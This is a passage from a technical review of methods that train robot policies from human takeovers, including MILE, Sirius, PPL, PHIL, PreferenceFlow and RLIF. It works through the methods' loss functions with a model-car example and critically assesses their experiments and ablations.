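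Learning a camera-based driving policy in 15 minutes is impressive, and a much harder test than learning the model car's three free numbers. But DAgger and HG-DAgger already address these failures. PVP4Real's copying loss is the same as HG-DAgger's, so training with the Q losses switched off would have provided the missing baseline. Peng and colleagues report no such run on either robot, nor one without the −1 label or the TD loss. The real-world results therefore show that takeovers are better training data than ordinary demonstrations, but they don't show that labeling rejected actions improves on copying the corrections alone.

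## MILE: a probability model of when people take over

EIL and PVP both treat each step of a run according to a fixed rule, but real supervisors sometimes let a mistake pass or take over when nothing is wrong. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), short for Model-based Intervention Learning, replaces EIL's fixed rule for takeovers with an estimate of how likely the person is to take over in each state. It trains the robot's policy so that these estimates fit the record of who was in control.

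### The person's decision

Korkmaz and Bıyık's example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. Someone who expects the robot to hit the jar will probably step in. They are less likely to step in if the jar is plastic, because the damage would be smaller. Whether a person takes over therefore depends on what they expect the robot to do and how bad the result would be.

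The person has to rely on an expectation because a robot can't usually announce each action before taking it. The model has three ingredients:

- π_h(a|s), the person's own policy, is the probability that they would choose action a in state s if they were in control.
- π̂(a|s), the person's mental model of the robot, is the probability with which they expect the robot to choose a.
- c is the cost of intervening, which is high if taking over is a nuisance and low if it is easy.

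Let Q(s, a) be the true value of an action for the task, with high values good. If a is the action the person would take, they take over with probability

Φ(Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) − c)

where the average is over the actions a′ that they expect from the robot. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. It turns any number into a probability, such as 0.16 for −1, 0.5 for 0 and 0.84 for 1. Statisticians call this a probit model. The better the person's own action looks compared with what they expect from the robot, the more likely they are to take over.

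The robot doesn't know Q, but Korkmaz and Bıyık can remove it from the formula. They assume that the person is a noisy expert who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The difference between two values is then equal to the difference between the logarithms of the person's two probabilities. After averaging over the actions the person might choose, the formula becomes

P(takeover | s) = Σ_a π_h(a|s) · Φ(ln π_h(a|s) − Σ_a′ π̂(a′|s) ln π_h(a′|s) − c)

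The likelihood of a step where the person takes over in state s and performs action a is π_h(a|s) · P(takeover | s). The likelihood of a step without a takeover is 1 − P(takeover | s).

(The first of these likelihoods doesn't quite follow from the model. If people take over mainly when they have a much better action in mind, the actions seen in takeovers should be better than π_h alone would predict. The published formula ignores this selection.)

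### What a step left alone is worth

Suppose c = 1 and the model car is approaching a bend, where it can either brake or go at full throttle. The person would brake with probability 0.9. If they expect the robot to brake with probability 0.9 too, the average of ln π_h over the expected actions is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33. For braking, ln π_h is only 0.22 above this average, and the probability of a takeover is 0.20. If they instead expect full throttle with probability 0.8, ln π_h for braking is 1.76 above the average, and the probability of a takeover rises to 0.71.

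The person therefore leaves the robot alone 80 per cent of the time when they expect it to brake and 29 per cent of the time when they expect it to speed, so a step left alone is 2.7 times as likely in the first case. If the two expectations start out equally likely, one such step raises the probability that the person expected braking to 73 per cent. EIL would only label the robot's action in that step "good enough".

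The strength of this evidence depends on c:

| Cost c | P(takeover), expects braking | P(takeover), expects full throttle | A step left alone favours braking by | A takeover favours full throttle by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 4.6 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 2.7 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 1.1 to 1 | 39 to 1 |

People take over often when it takes no effort, so a step without a takeover is informative. If taking over requires a lot of effort, they put up with more, so a step without a takeover shows very little, while a takeover is strong evidence that they expected something bad. Ten steps without a takeover at c = 3 provide as much evidence as one at c = 1.

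### Training the policy

MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also stands in for π_h, since the aim is a robot that acts as the person would. The other represents the person's mental model, and the robot discards it after training. When actions are continuous, the loss is

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂

with λ = 0.5 in the experiments. J₁ scores the predictions of when the person takes over. It adds −ln P(takeover | s) for each step under human control and −ln(1 − P(takeover | s)) for each step left alone. J₂ adds −ln π(a|s) for each of the person's actions, where π is the robot's policy. This is ordinary copying of the corrections, as in HG-DAgger. For a robot with a short list of actions, Korkmaz and Bıyık use a single loss in which "no takeover" counts as one more possible choice by the person.

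J₁ doesn't fall to zero when the robot's policy has no preference between actions, unlike EIL's hinge losses without a margin. Under such a policy, the predicted takeover probability is Φ(−c) in every state, or 0.16 for c = 1. In the skidding run, where the person drove for 15 of the 100 steps, this gives an average J₁ of 0.42. Training can reduce it by finding a policy under which the predicted probability is high at some steps and low at others.

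### Sirius and sample weighting

An earlier method, Sirius, uses takeovers and the steps before them without modelling the person's decision. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) trains it by weighted behaviour cloning, in which the robot copies recorded actions and a weight determines how much each one counts. IWR weights the data so that takeovers make up half of what the robot trains on, a share that *BlenDAgger* (2026) still uses. Sirius also gives takeovers half the weight, but it preserves the natural share of any full demonstrations and gives a weight of 0 to the 15 steps before each takeover, because the operator took about two seconds to react. In the skidding run, each of the 15 takeover steps would have a weight of 0.5/0.15 = 3.3, steps 46 to 60 would have 0, and the other 70 steps would have 0.5/0.7 = 0.7. When Liu and colleagues gave the pre-takeover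 steps the same weight as other robot steps, the success rate fell in two simulated assembly tasks. They report that Sirius as a whole raised success rates over the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on a real arm, though each real result comes from one training run and each task had a single operator. Giving the bad steps a weight of 0 only stops the robot from copying them, whereas EIL also trains against them. In a later comparison in *ARMADA* (2025), the human intervention rate fell by 8.8 percentage points over three evaluation rounds with Sirius and by 23.3 points with a newer system.

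Korkmaz and Bıyık object that IWR and Sirius still train the policy to copy the robot's own action wherever the person didn't step in. MILE only requires that the person's choice not to step in be plausible under its model of the person, so the policy can depart from the robot's action at those steps if the rest of the data supports it.

### Simulated supervisors that follow the model

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, and using a robot arm to open a drawer, press a button and insert a peg. In each task, a weak policy controlled the robot and a better-trained one served as the expert. MILE's own formula determined when the expert took over. For the expert's mental model, the researchers cloned the weak policy from 100 of its runs. They adjusted c so that the expert was in control for less than 30 per cent of the steps.

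MILE trained on 15 runs for each arm task and 5 for the lander. It was compared with HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius, a version with a plain neural network in place of the probit model, and RLIF, which uses takeovers as penalties in reinforcement learning. Each of these methods received data until it had as many interventions as MILE. Over three repetitions, MILE had the best average result on every task, although HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius tied with it on the lander and RLIF tied with it on the peg.

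In a second test, on the drawer and peg tasks, the researchers retrained each method after every run for 20 runs. According to the paper, MILE matched the expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it, while most baselines fell short. The *MILE* project page instead describes the level MILE exceeded as that of the weak policy with the expert's help, which is probably an easier target.

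These tests favour MILE because the simulated expert takes over for exactly the reasons built into the training loss, much as the programmed expert in the EIL simulator shared EIL's features. They show that MILE can recover a good policy when its model of the person is correct, but not whether that model is correct.

The baselines were also run without the expert demonstrations they normally start from. When Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied up to five demonstrations of the drawer task, the copying methods improved until they were competitive with MILE, then levelled off at about the expert's success rate. RLIF remained behind MILE even with five. Much of MILE's lead over copying on this task may therefore come from needing no demonstrations, an advantage that matters less when someone can record five.

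No experiment removes only the steps without a takeover. HG-DAgger is the nearest comparison, because MILE with λ = 0 would train only on the corrections. But setting λ = 0 also removes the information in the timing of the takeovers. Deleting only the steps without a takeover from J₁ would be a poor test, since a model that predicted a takeover everywhere would then fit perfectly. IWR and Sirius are more useful comparisons because they also train on these steps. MILE beat both on all three arm tasks, so the way a method uses the steps seems to matter, at least with supervisors who follow MILE's formula.

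### A real arm and ten participants

In the real-robot test, a person supervised a WidowX arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The policy received webcam images and the gripper's position. The researchers had first trained it on 120 human demonstrations, but it still couldn't complete the task. The person could take over at any time with a game controller. Each method then trained the policy for six rounds, with three new supervised runs per round.

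MILE reached a success rate of 80 per cent after four rounds, or 12 supervised runs, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved. This is better evidence than the simulations because a human decided when to take over. The paper's text doesn't include the number of test trials or whether the researchers repeated the training, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap was due to chance. MILE used no demonstrations during these rounds, but it started from a policy trained on 120 of them.

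Korkmaz and Bıyık also recruited ten people, aged 20 to 28, to test how well the model predicts real takeovers on the same task. The participants practised with the controls and watched three runs of the initial policy. Each then supervised five runs, and then the researchers trained the policy once. In a second session, each participant supervised five rounds of two runs, with training after every round.

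The participants controlled the robot roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so always predicting "no takeover" would be right for 60 to 70 per cent of the steps. MILE's model predicted takeovers better than this rule, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds to classify takeovers. Unless the researchers pooled data across participants, the network had little training data, with only eight runs by that participant even in the last round. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate, but they did not rate a policy trained by any other method.

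Korkmaz and Bıyık conclude that the model mirrors how people intervene. But in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) say that the MILE paper doesn't evaluate whether its model reflects how people decide. That is slightly unfair, because MILE's user study did compare the model's predictions with real takeovers. Still, beating two weak predictors doesn't show that people compare their own action with an expected one, or weigh the difference against a cost.

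### If the picture of the person is wrong

MILE assumes that the person's mental model of the robot is accurate, which Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation. They did not test what happens when that model is wrong, but the formula gives some idea.

Suppose the robot is about to enter the bend at full throttle. The person expects it to brake, perhaps because it braked properly on the last few laps, and leaves it alone. Let MILE's policy network brake with probability 0.9 and its mental-model network assign probability 0.8 to full throttle, correctly predicting the robot's action. With c = 1, MILE gives a 29 per cent chance that the person leaves the robot alone at this step, so its loss is −ln 0.29 = 1.22.

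Training can lower the loss to 0.22 by changing the mental model to give braking a probability of 0.9. This is the right explanation, because the person trusted the robot too much. But training can also lower the loss to 0.21 by changing the policy to give full throttle a probability of 0.8, which teaches the robot the mistake the person failed to foresee. J₁ can't distinguish the two explanations because it doesn't include the robot's actual action. Corrections from similar bends would help, as would a good starting point for the mental model. On the real arm, the researchers trained the initial mental model on the same three runs they showed the participants. That fits a person's expectations at the start of a session, but people may revise them as the robot changes.

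People's expectations may also affect takeovers in the opposite of the way the formula implies. Under the formula, takeovers should become less likely when the robot looks more competent, because the expected value of its next action rises. In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues report, people tended to step in earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it unnecessarily.

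The cost c is another assumption about the person. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand for each task, together with a number σ that stretches the normal curve, because log-probabilities differ greatly in scale between policies. For the real arm they used c = 70 and σ = 100. If the person expects the robot to do as well as they would, the probability of a takeover at that step is Φ(−70/100), or 24 per cent. For the lander, with c = 3 and σ = 1, it is 0.1 per cent. These settings may make training work, but they don't measure the effort a takeover requires. The paper lists only one pair of values for the real arm, although a cautious supervisor and a relaxed one would need different values.

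### Ten steps of hesitation

The other main limitation is that MILE treats every step as a new decision based on the current state. In the arm tasks the networks also receive the three previous states, but that history is very short. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may watch for longer, for instance waiting for the robot to fail in a way they can still repair. Zhu and colleagues saw this in their traffic experiments, where supervisors sometimes noticed the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover.

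The skidding run shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose the person thinks the car is misbehaving from step 51 to step 60 but waits before taking over. If the probability of a takeover at each step were 0.71, the chance of ten steps in a row without one would be about 5 in a million. If the driving were fine and the probability were 0.20, the chance would be 11 per cent. J₁ sums the logarithms of these probabilities, so the ten steps of hesitation count as evidence, by a factor of about 23,000, that the person found the skid acceptable. One step without a takeover may be weak evidence, but the model treats ten consecutive steps as ten independent judgements when they may all reflect one decision to wait.

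Raising c to 3 reduces the factor to 2.7, but it weakens the evidence from steps 1 to 50 just as much, even though the person really was content during those steps. A designer could instead leave the last steps before each takeover out of J₁, as Sirius leaves them out of copying, but someone would again have to guess how many steps to leave out. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that the model could maintain a belief about what the robot will do and update it during the run.

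The same assumption means that the model treats each of the person's 15 steps during the takeover as a fresh decision to intervene. This implies that at step 74 the person still expects the robot to do badly, although by then the car may be back in the middle of the track and the person just finishing the manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues and *Q-OIL* also both found that the timing of real takeovers depends on how the robot has been doing over a longer stretch, which contradicts the step-by-step assumption.

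## Preference losses built from takeovers

MILE has to estimate how likely a takeover is at every step, and it can go wrong if people don't decide when to take over the way its formula assumes. A takeover also supports a weaker claim that needs no such model, namely that the person's action was better in that state than the one the robot would have taken. The state and the two actions form a preference pair. Researchers usually get these pairs by showing people two alternatives and asking which is better, but a takeover supplies the comparison without anyone having to ask.

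### The loss for one pair

Suppose the car is sliding at step 61, and its policy would choose full throttle with probability 0.6, braking with 0.2 and coasting with 0.2. It picks full throttle, and the person takes over and brakes. EIL's third constraint would rank braking above both alternatives, but the preference pair ranks it only above full throttle, the action the person rejected. If −ln π(a|s) serves as EIL's score, where low is good, the pair's constraint becomes π(brake) > π(full throttle). The pair doesn't rank braking against coasting, which the person might have been just as happy with.

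A common loss for such a pair is

−ln σ(β ln π(a⁺|s) − β ln π(a⁻|s))

where a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the rejected one, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β controls how sharply the loss reacts. With β = 1, σ(…) is just π(a⁺)/(π(a⁺) + π(a⁻)). For the sliding car that is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the loss is 1.39. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.29.

If the policy is equally likely to take either action, the loss is 0.69, whereas it would be zero under EIL's hinge without a margin. The pair also determines only which action should rank higher, while PVP's labels of +1 and −1 set a target value for each action.

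But the loss never reaches zero, and training can keep lowering it in ways that don't help. A policy that brakes with probability 0.1, goes full throttle with probability 0.01 and otherwise coasts has a loss of 0.10. That is lower than the swapped policy's loss, yet this policy brakes half as often as the original one. Preference methods therefore need something else to limit how far the policy moves.

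### Carrying the pair into the future

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), by Cai and colleagues, applies each pair to states the robot has not reached yet. If a person steps in early, the car never gets into serious trouble, so the corrections contain no examples of what to do there. PPL fills the gap with predictions:

1. Every ten steps, or once a second, the policy proposes an action. A prediction model works out where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps, and the person sees the path as dots on a screen.
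2. If the person lets the car drive on, the algorithm stores nothing.
3. If the person takes over, the algorithm records their action a_h at each step and samples the action a_n that the policy would have taken.
4. It predicts the next L states under repeated a_n. It then stores "a_h is better than a_n" for the current state and for each of the L predicted ones.

The policy trains on these pairs with β = 0.1 and also copies the person's actions in the states where the person took them. With L = 4, each takeover step yields five pairs, so a takeover of 15 steps yields 75. EIL's window includes states the robot visited before the takeover, whereas PPL uses states the robot would have reached if the person had not taken over.

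PPL treats a takeover as an implicit rejection of the robot's proposal. The person has some basis for rejecting it, because they saw where it would lead. But the display changes only every ten steps, while the algorithm samples a new rejected action at each step of the takeover, so the person never saw most of the actions they supposedly rejected. Steps where the person doesn't intervene are left out of the loss. This seems wasteful, because letting the robot follow a predicted path after looking at it is a clearer sign of approval than not intervening without seeing one.

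### How far ahead to predict

PPL assumes the person's correction would still be right a few steps later. For a car drifting towards a wall, steering away is probably right both now and 0.4 seconds from now, but two seconds from now the car might need to brake instead. A longer horizon L therefore covers more of the dangerous states but gives them worse labels.

Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a theorem. Let J(π_h) and J(π_n) be the discounted total rewards that the person's policy and the robot's would earn under the task's true reward, which the algorithm never observes. Then

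J(π_h) − J(π_n) ≤ U/(1 − γ) · [√((ε + 4(βM + ln 2)δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist]

- δ_dist is the distance between the states the robot's policy visits and the states in the preference data, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap).
- δ_pref measures on the same scale how far the stored pairs differ from the pairs one would get if the person and the robot both chose afresh in each state.
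- ε is how much higher the policy's preference loss is than the person's.
- U is the largest difference in value between two actions in the same state, M is the largest difference in their log-probabilities, and γ is the discount factor.

Cai and colleagues argue that raising L lowers δ_dist because the data then include more of the states the robot is heading for. They argue that it also raises δ_pref because the copied corrections fit those states less well.

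The theorem gives the direction of the trade-off but can't be used to choose L. By the definition of U, the gap in reward can't exceed U/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the square bracket is below 1. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0, a δ_pref of about 0.07 is enough to push the bracket past 1. A δ_dist of 0.5 is also enough, and a policy reaches that value if it spends half its discounted time in states that the preference data don't cover. The data probably don't cover ordinary, uninterrupted driving, because PPL discards the steps where the human didn't intervene.

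Cai and colleagues chose L by experiment. In MetaDrive, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. They used L = 4 for driving and for wiping a table, and L = 6 for fitting a nut on a peg. Like EIL, PPL therefore still has a window length to tune.

### What the pairs add in PPL

The table compares PPL with PVP, the best earlier method in all four comparisons. Supervisor steps are those in which the person or program was in control.

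| Task and supervisor | Supervisor's own success | PVP: success | PVP: supervisor steps | PPL: success | PPL: supervisor steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, human | 0.95 | 0.46 | 4,900 | 0.76 | 2,900 |
| MetaDrive, program | 0.83 | 0.56 | 2,500 | 0.80 | 1,200 |
| Wiping a table, program | 0.84 | 0.58 | 2,300 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Fitting a nut, program | 0.60 | 0.35 | 49,000 | 0.51 | 48,000 |

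With the programmed supervisors, PPL nearly matched the supervisor's success rate in driving and wiping, and it needed fewer total steps than PVP in both. All of these tests were in simulation.

The ablations are more useful for judging what the rejected action contributes. Cai and colleagues ran them in MetaDrive with the programmed supervisor and 10,000 steps per method:

| What the policy trains on | Success |
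|---|---|
| Copying the corrections | 0.42 |
| Copying the corrections, also at the predicted states | 0.36 |
| Pairs without copying | 0.04 |
| Pairs with a random preferred action, plus copying | 0.45 |
| Pairs and copying (full PPL) | 0.81 |

Adding the pairs to plain copying nearly doubled the success rate. Copying the person's action at the predicted states didn't help, so the extra states seem to be useful only together with the rejected action. This is some of the strongest evidence that a takeover contains more than the correction. Testing pairs only at the states the person actually reached (L = 0) would strengthen it by separating the effect of the rejected action from that of prediction, but the horizons that Cai and colleagues discuss start at 2.

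The programmed supervisor's takeover rule fits PPL's assumptions unusually well, because the rule uses predictions along the robot's path and PPL attaches its preference pairs to states along the same kind of path. The result of 0.76 with humans suggests that PPL can also work without such a close match, but the ablations were not repeated with humans.

The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. The main version used the simulator to look ahead, and replacing it with a simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary lowered success only from 0.81 to 0.78. The choice of preference loss mattered far more. DPO, a related loss that also needs a reference policy (here one cloned from 10,000 expert steps), reached 0.80, but IPO and SLiC-HF reached only 0.35 and 0.32, which is worse than copying alone.

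### Treating the release as acceptance

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real robot arms and also uses the moment when the person hands back control. Its system, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), shows the arm's planned motion in a headset as a path in the actual workspace. The policy plans 30 actions (1.5 seconds of motion) at a time and replans every 10 steps. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the arm follows it.

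The policy keeps planning during the takeover, and the operator still sees its plans. PHIL treats the plans shown while the operator stays in control as rejected, and the latest plan shown when the operator lets go as accepted. It pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the arm actually carried out from the same state.

Suppose the operator is in control from step 61 to step 95, and the policy makes plans at steps 70, 80 and 90. The plan from step 90 is on display when the operator lets go, so PHIL treats it as accepted and leaves it out. It pairs the rejected plan from step 70 with the actions performed in steps 70 to 99, and the rejected plan from step 80 with those performed in steps 80 to 109. In the second pair, the operator performed only the first 16 of the preferred actions, and the other 14 came from the robot after the release. A short takeover can yield no pairs. If the operator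 had let go at step 75, the plan from step 70 would have been the only one, and PHIL would have left it out as accepted.

The release therefore affects the loss mainly by removing a label. PHIL doesn't train the policy towards the accepted plan as such. Steps where the human didn't intervene enter the loss only if they come soon after a release and fall inside a preferred stretch. Steps before the takeover and runs without a takeover never enter it.

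Generative policies like those PHIL trains don't readily give the probability of an action sequence A, so the loss uses ℓ(A), the policy's error in imitating A. For a preferred sequence A⁺ and a rejected sequence A⁻, the loss is −ln σ(β(ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺))), which falls as the policy's error on A⁺ decreases relative to its error on A⁻. PHIL also trains the policy by ordinary imitation of the original demonstrations.

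### Better data or a better loss?

Jiang and colleagues report that PHIL achieved an average success rate of 70.3 per cent with one policy, compared with 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger, and 76.9 per cent compared with 57.8 per cent with a larger pretrained policy. But PHIL learned from proactive corrections, while HG-DAgger learned from reactive ones, which an operator without the headset made after watching the robot's motion. These comparisons therefore changed both the data and the loss.

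A separate experiment with the first policy varied them one at a time. The tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer, with 25 trials each and five episodes of corrections. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks, which was 16 per cent before any corrections.

| Corrections | Copying (HG-DAgger) | Preference loss (PHIL) |
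|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 37% | 31% |
| Proactive | 40% | 54% |
| Two proactive episodes, three reactive | 52% | 12% |

With proactive data, both methods trained on the same preferred actions, so the rise from 40 to 54 per cent is a fair measure of what the rejected plans and the preference loss added. Most of the rise came from the towel (40 to 68 per cent) and the carrot (28 to 52). Success on the lemon rose by 4 points and on the banana did not change. A difference of 14 successes in 100 trials is about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

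In the other rows, the preference loss did worse than copying. The gap was slight on reactive data, possibly because operators without a headset never saw the plans that PHIL counted as rejected. On mixed data, the preference loss left the policy worse than it had been before training, while copying did almost as well as PHIL's best result. It is strange that the mixture did so much worse than either kind of data alone. The loss itself may be the cause, because training can lower it by making the policy very bad at reproducing the rejected plans without making it any better at reproducing the preferred ones. PPL collapsed when Cai and colleagues removed its copying term, and PHIL copies only the original demonstrations, not the corrections. Adding a copying term for the corrections would be an easy way to test this explanation.

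The headset more clearly reduced recovery movements made when nothing had gone wrong, which were common in policies trained on reactive corrections. Among policies trained by copying, Jiang and colleagues counted 214 of these movements in 120 successful episodes after reactive training and 21 after proactive training. The movements resemble the weaving of HG-DAgger's model car, and the drop suggests that earlier takeovers can fix much of that problem without changing the loss.

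### Steering a frozen policy

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate preference network on takeovers and uses it to adjust the policy's actions as the robot works, without changing the policy's parameters. The policy is π0.5, a large pretrained model tuned beforehand on 50 demonstrations per task.

For each stretch of ten human actions in a takeover, PreferenceFlow samples a new plan from the frozen policy at the same starting state and treats the human's actions (a⁺) as preferred to that plan (a⁻). It then trains a score F(s, a), with higher meaning better, on the loss −ln σ((F(s, a⁺) − F(s, a⁻))/τ), where τ is a constant. The person never saw the rejected plan, which is not the one that made them step in and could even be good, because the policy's output is partly random. The implicit signal is therefore only that the policy's typical behaviour is worse than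 the human's wherever the person is in control. The method does not use the steps before a takeover, the moment the person hands back control, or the steps where the person chose not to intervene.

The frozen policy generates a plan by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it towards a plausible action in small steps. At time t (from 0 to 1), a learned velocity v gives the direction. PreferenceFlow adds a push towards a higher score:

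new a = a + δ(v + λ∇F)

where δ is the step size, λ sets the strength of the push, and ∇F is the direction in which the score rises fastest, measured at the estimated end point a + (1 − t)v. In one dimension, with a = 0.2, v = 1, δ = 0.1, λ = 1 and a slope of 0.4, the action moves to 0.34 rather than 0.30.

Two extra penalties limit the push. One penalises slopes of F above a set threshold. The other penalises any slope near the actions in the original demonstrations, where the policy should need no help. Steps where the person didn't intervene could have served a similar purpose, since the person presumably saw no need for a push there either, but Tang and colleagues used only the demonstrations.

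### PreferenceFlow against copying

In the test, a real robot arm had to insert four kinds of connector, with 50 trials per task. The copying baseline fine-tuned the same starting policy on human takeovers, apparently from the same 50 episodes per task.

| Method | Ethernet | USB | SATA | Charger | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 66% | 70% | 68% | 72% | 69.0% |
| Copying the takeovers | 82% | 84% | 88% | 84% | 84.5% |
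| PreferenceFlow | 90% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 90.5% |

PreferenceFlow succeeded in 181 of 200 trials, and copying succeeded in 169. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 12.5 points. PreferenceFlow was ahead on all four tasks, which makes chance a slightly less likely explanation, but the interval doesn't account for variation between training runs. Copying alone achieved 15.5 points of PreferenceFlow's 21.5-point improvement over the frozen policy.

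The 6 points also probably don't come from the preference pairs. When Tang and colleagues trained the score on the preference loss alone, the robot couldn't run stably with the push at its normal strength. They reduced the push until it could, and the robot then succeeded 69.0 per cent of the time, the same as with the frozen policy. Removing only the penalty near demonstrated actions gave 74.5 per cent, and removing only the limit on slopes gave 81.0. All three figures are below the 84.5 per cent for copying. PreferenceFlow also reused the 50 demonstrations while it learned from the takeovers, whereas the copying baseline trained only on takeovers at that stage and may have lost some of what it had learned earlier. A baseline that copied both the takeovers and the demonstrations would be a fairer comparison.

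The result therefore supports the claim that a preference model with the right restraints can do about as well as copying, and perhaps better, without changing the policy. It doesn't show that the rejected plans contain information that the corrections lack.

Other tests do show that the score learned something. When Tang and colleagues randomly reversed the labels within pairs, success fell to 63.5 per cent. When they used the score only to pick the best of five plans from the frozen policy, with no push, success rose to 92.0 per cent. This suggests that the policy often had a good plan available but did not reliably choose it.

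It is less clear what the score learned. In every pair, the preferred actions are the human's and the rejected ones are the policy's, so a model can fit all the labels by recognising how human hands move, even if the movement is no better. Tang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why success fell to 77.0 per cent when they let the network compare the actions within a plan, which makes an overall style easier to detect. The same concern applies to PPL and PHIL.

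### Pairs that include the steps left alone

A preference loss can use the steps where the person did not intervene if it compares stretches of driving instead of two actions in one state. Zhu and colleagues do this in their method for late takeovers. They assume that the person keeps a running total of the robot's errors over a window of, for example, 30 steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α. A stretch that ends in a takeover should therefore have a higher total than one where the person did not intervene, even if the two stretches come from different runs.

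This holds only if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that ended in a takeover as during the one they left alone. If they took over at a tolerance of 5, that stretch had a cost above 5, and a stretch they left alone at a tolerance of 3 had a cost of at most 3. With the tolerances reversed, the first cost would be above 3 and the second at most 5, so either could be higher. The supervisor therefore has to report how late each takeover was. Training then fits the learned cost to the valid pairs with the same kind of logistic loss, applied to the summed costs of the two stretches.

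These comparisons were not enough by themselves either. When nothing else constrained the cost function, the car in the traffic tests became fast and reckless. As in PPL and PreferenceFlow, ranking recorded behaviour probably leaves the learned function too loosely constrained outside that behaviour.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) builds preference pairs from the steps just before a takeover. The simplest version assumes that each state is better than the next until the person steps in. In the skidding run, this would turn the robot's first 60 steps into 59 pairs, including one that ranks step 20 above step 21, although the person was content with both. Runs without a takeover contribute no pairs.

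Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values could be used to identify a person's goal and predict when they would step in, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm. Pairs from before the takeover predicted its timing to within 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for pairs that ranked the corrected motion above the planned one. The correction pairs were better for identifying the goal. A version that assumed the robot first improves and then deteriorates did worse on both tests than one that assumed a steady decline, although it seems more realistic.

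The timing result is less impressive than it looks, because a value trained to fall at every step until the takeover may partly track elapsed time. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy on these values, so we don't know whether learning them would improve a robot's behavior.

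## Why avoiding takeovers may not be enough to do the task

EIL aims for a robot that its supervisor never has to interrupt, but such a robot may still fail to do its job. Pronovost and colleagues show this with Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a landing area. A supervising program makes an emergency stop whenever the craft descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid stops by landing gently or by never going near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay in the air.

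### Takeovers as a reward

That policy came from RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), which turns takeovers into a reward instead of constraints. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. In the skidding run, step 60 gets −1 and the other 99 steps get 0. The Bellman equation carries the penalty back to earlier mistakes, such as the fast entry into the bend.

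The person's actions also go into the training data, but RLIF doesn't try to copy them. Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake at the last moment, whereas penalizing the intervention teaches it to avoid such situations. The robot can then, in principle, outperform its supervisor.

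In simulation it did, as the table shows with results for the weakest supervisor in each of three tasks. A score of 100 in walking and hopping matches a reference expert, and the pen scores are percentage success rates.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, informed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
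| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

(The high score for random takeovers in hopping probably owes a lot to the 50 expert runs in RLIF's starting data. Behaviour cloning alone scored 65 on that task.)

These supervisors performed the task badly but were very good at judging when to take over. In the informed condition, they usually took over when a separate value function rated their own action clearly above the robot's. In the walking task, that function was trained on data from a near-perfect policy. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one trained on data from a 60 per cent policy, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67, and with data from a 10 per cent policy it fell to 34. The timing of the takeovers therefore supplied much of the information about the task. HG-DAgger's supervisors had no such function and took over when their action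 differed enough from the robot's, so the comparison between RLIF and HG-DAgger changes both the learning method and the quality of the timing.

RLIF also worked with a human operator on a real arm. It succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts at inserting a peg after six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and in 95 per cent of attempts at unfolding a cloth after seven. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the operator took over whenever the policy seemed to be performing poorly, so an arm that just hovered above the hole would presumably have led to a takeover.

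### How small tolerances add up

Luo and colleagues prove a bound for supervisors of this kind. Suppose the supervisor tolerates any action that costs at most δ in future reward compared with their preferred action. The learned policy then falls short of the best possible total reward by at most the shortfall of the supervisor's own policy or of the policy they judge by, whichever is smaller, plus

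δε / (1 − γ)

The learned policy acts differently from each of those two policies in some share of states, and ε is the larger share. The division by 1 − γ appears because the supervisor judges each action separately, so a robot can lose up to δ at every step.

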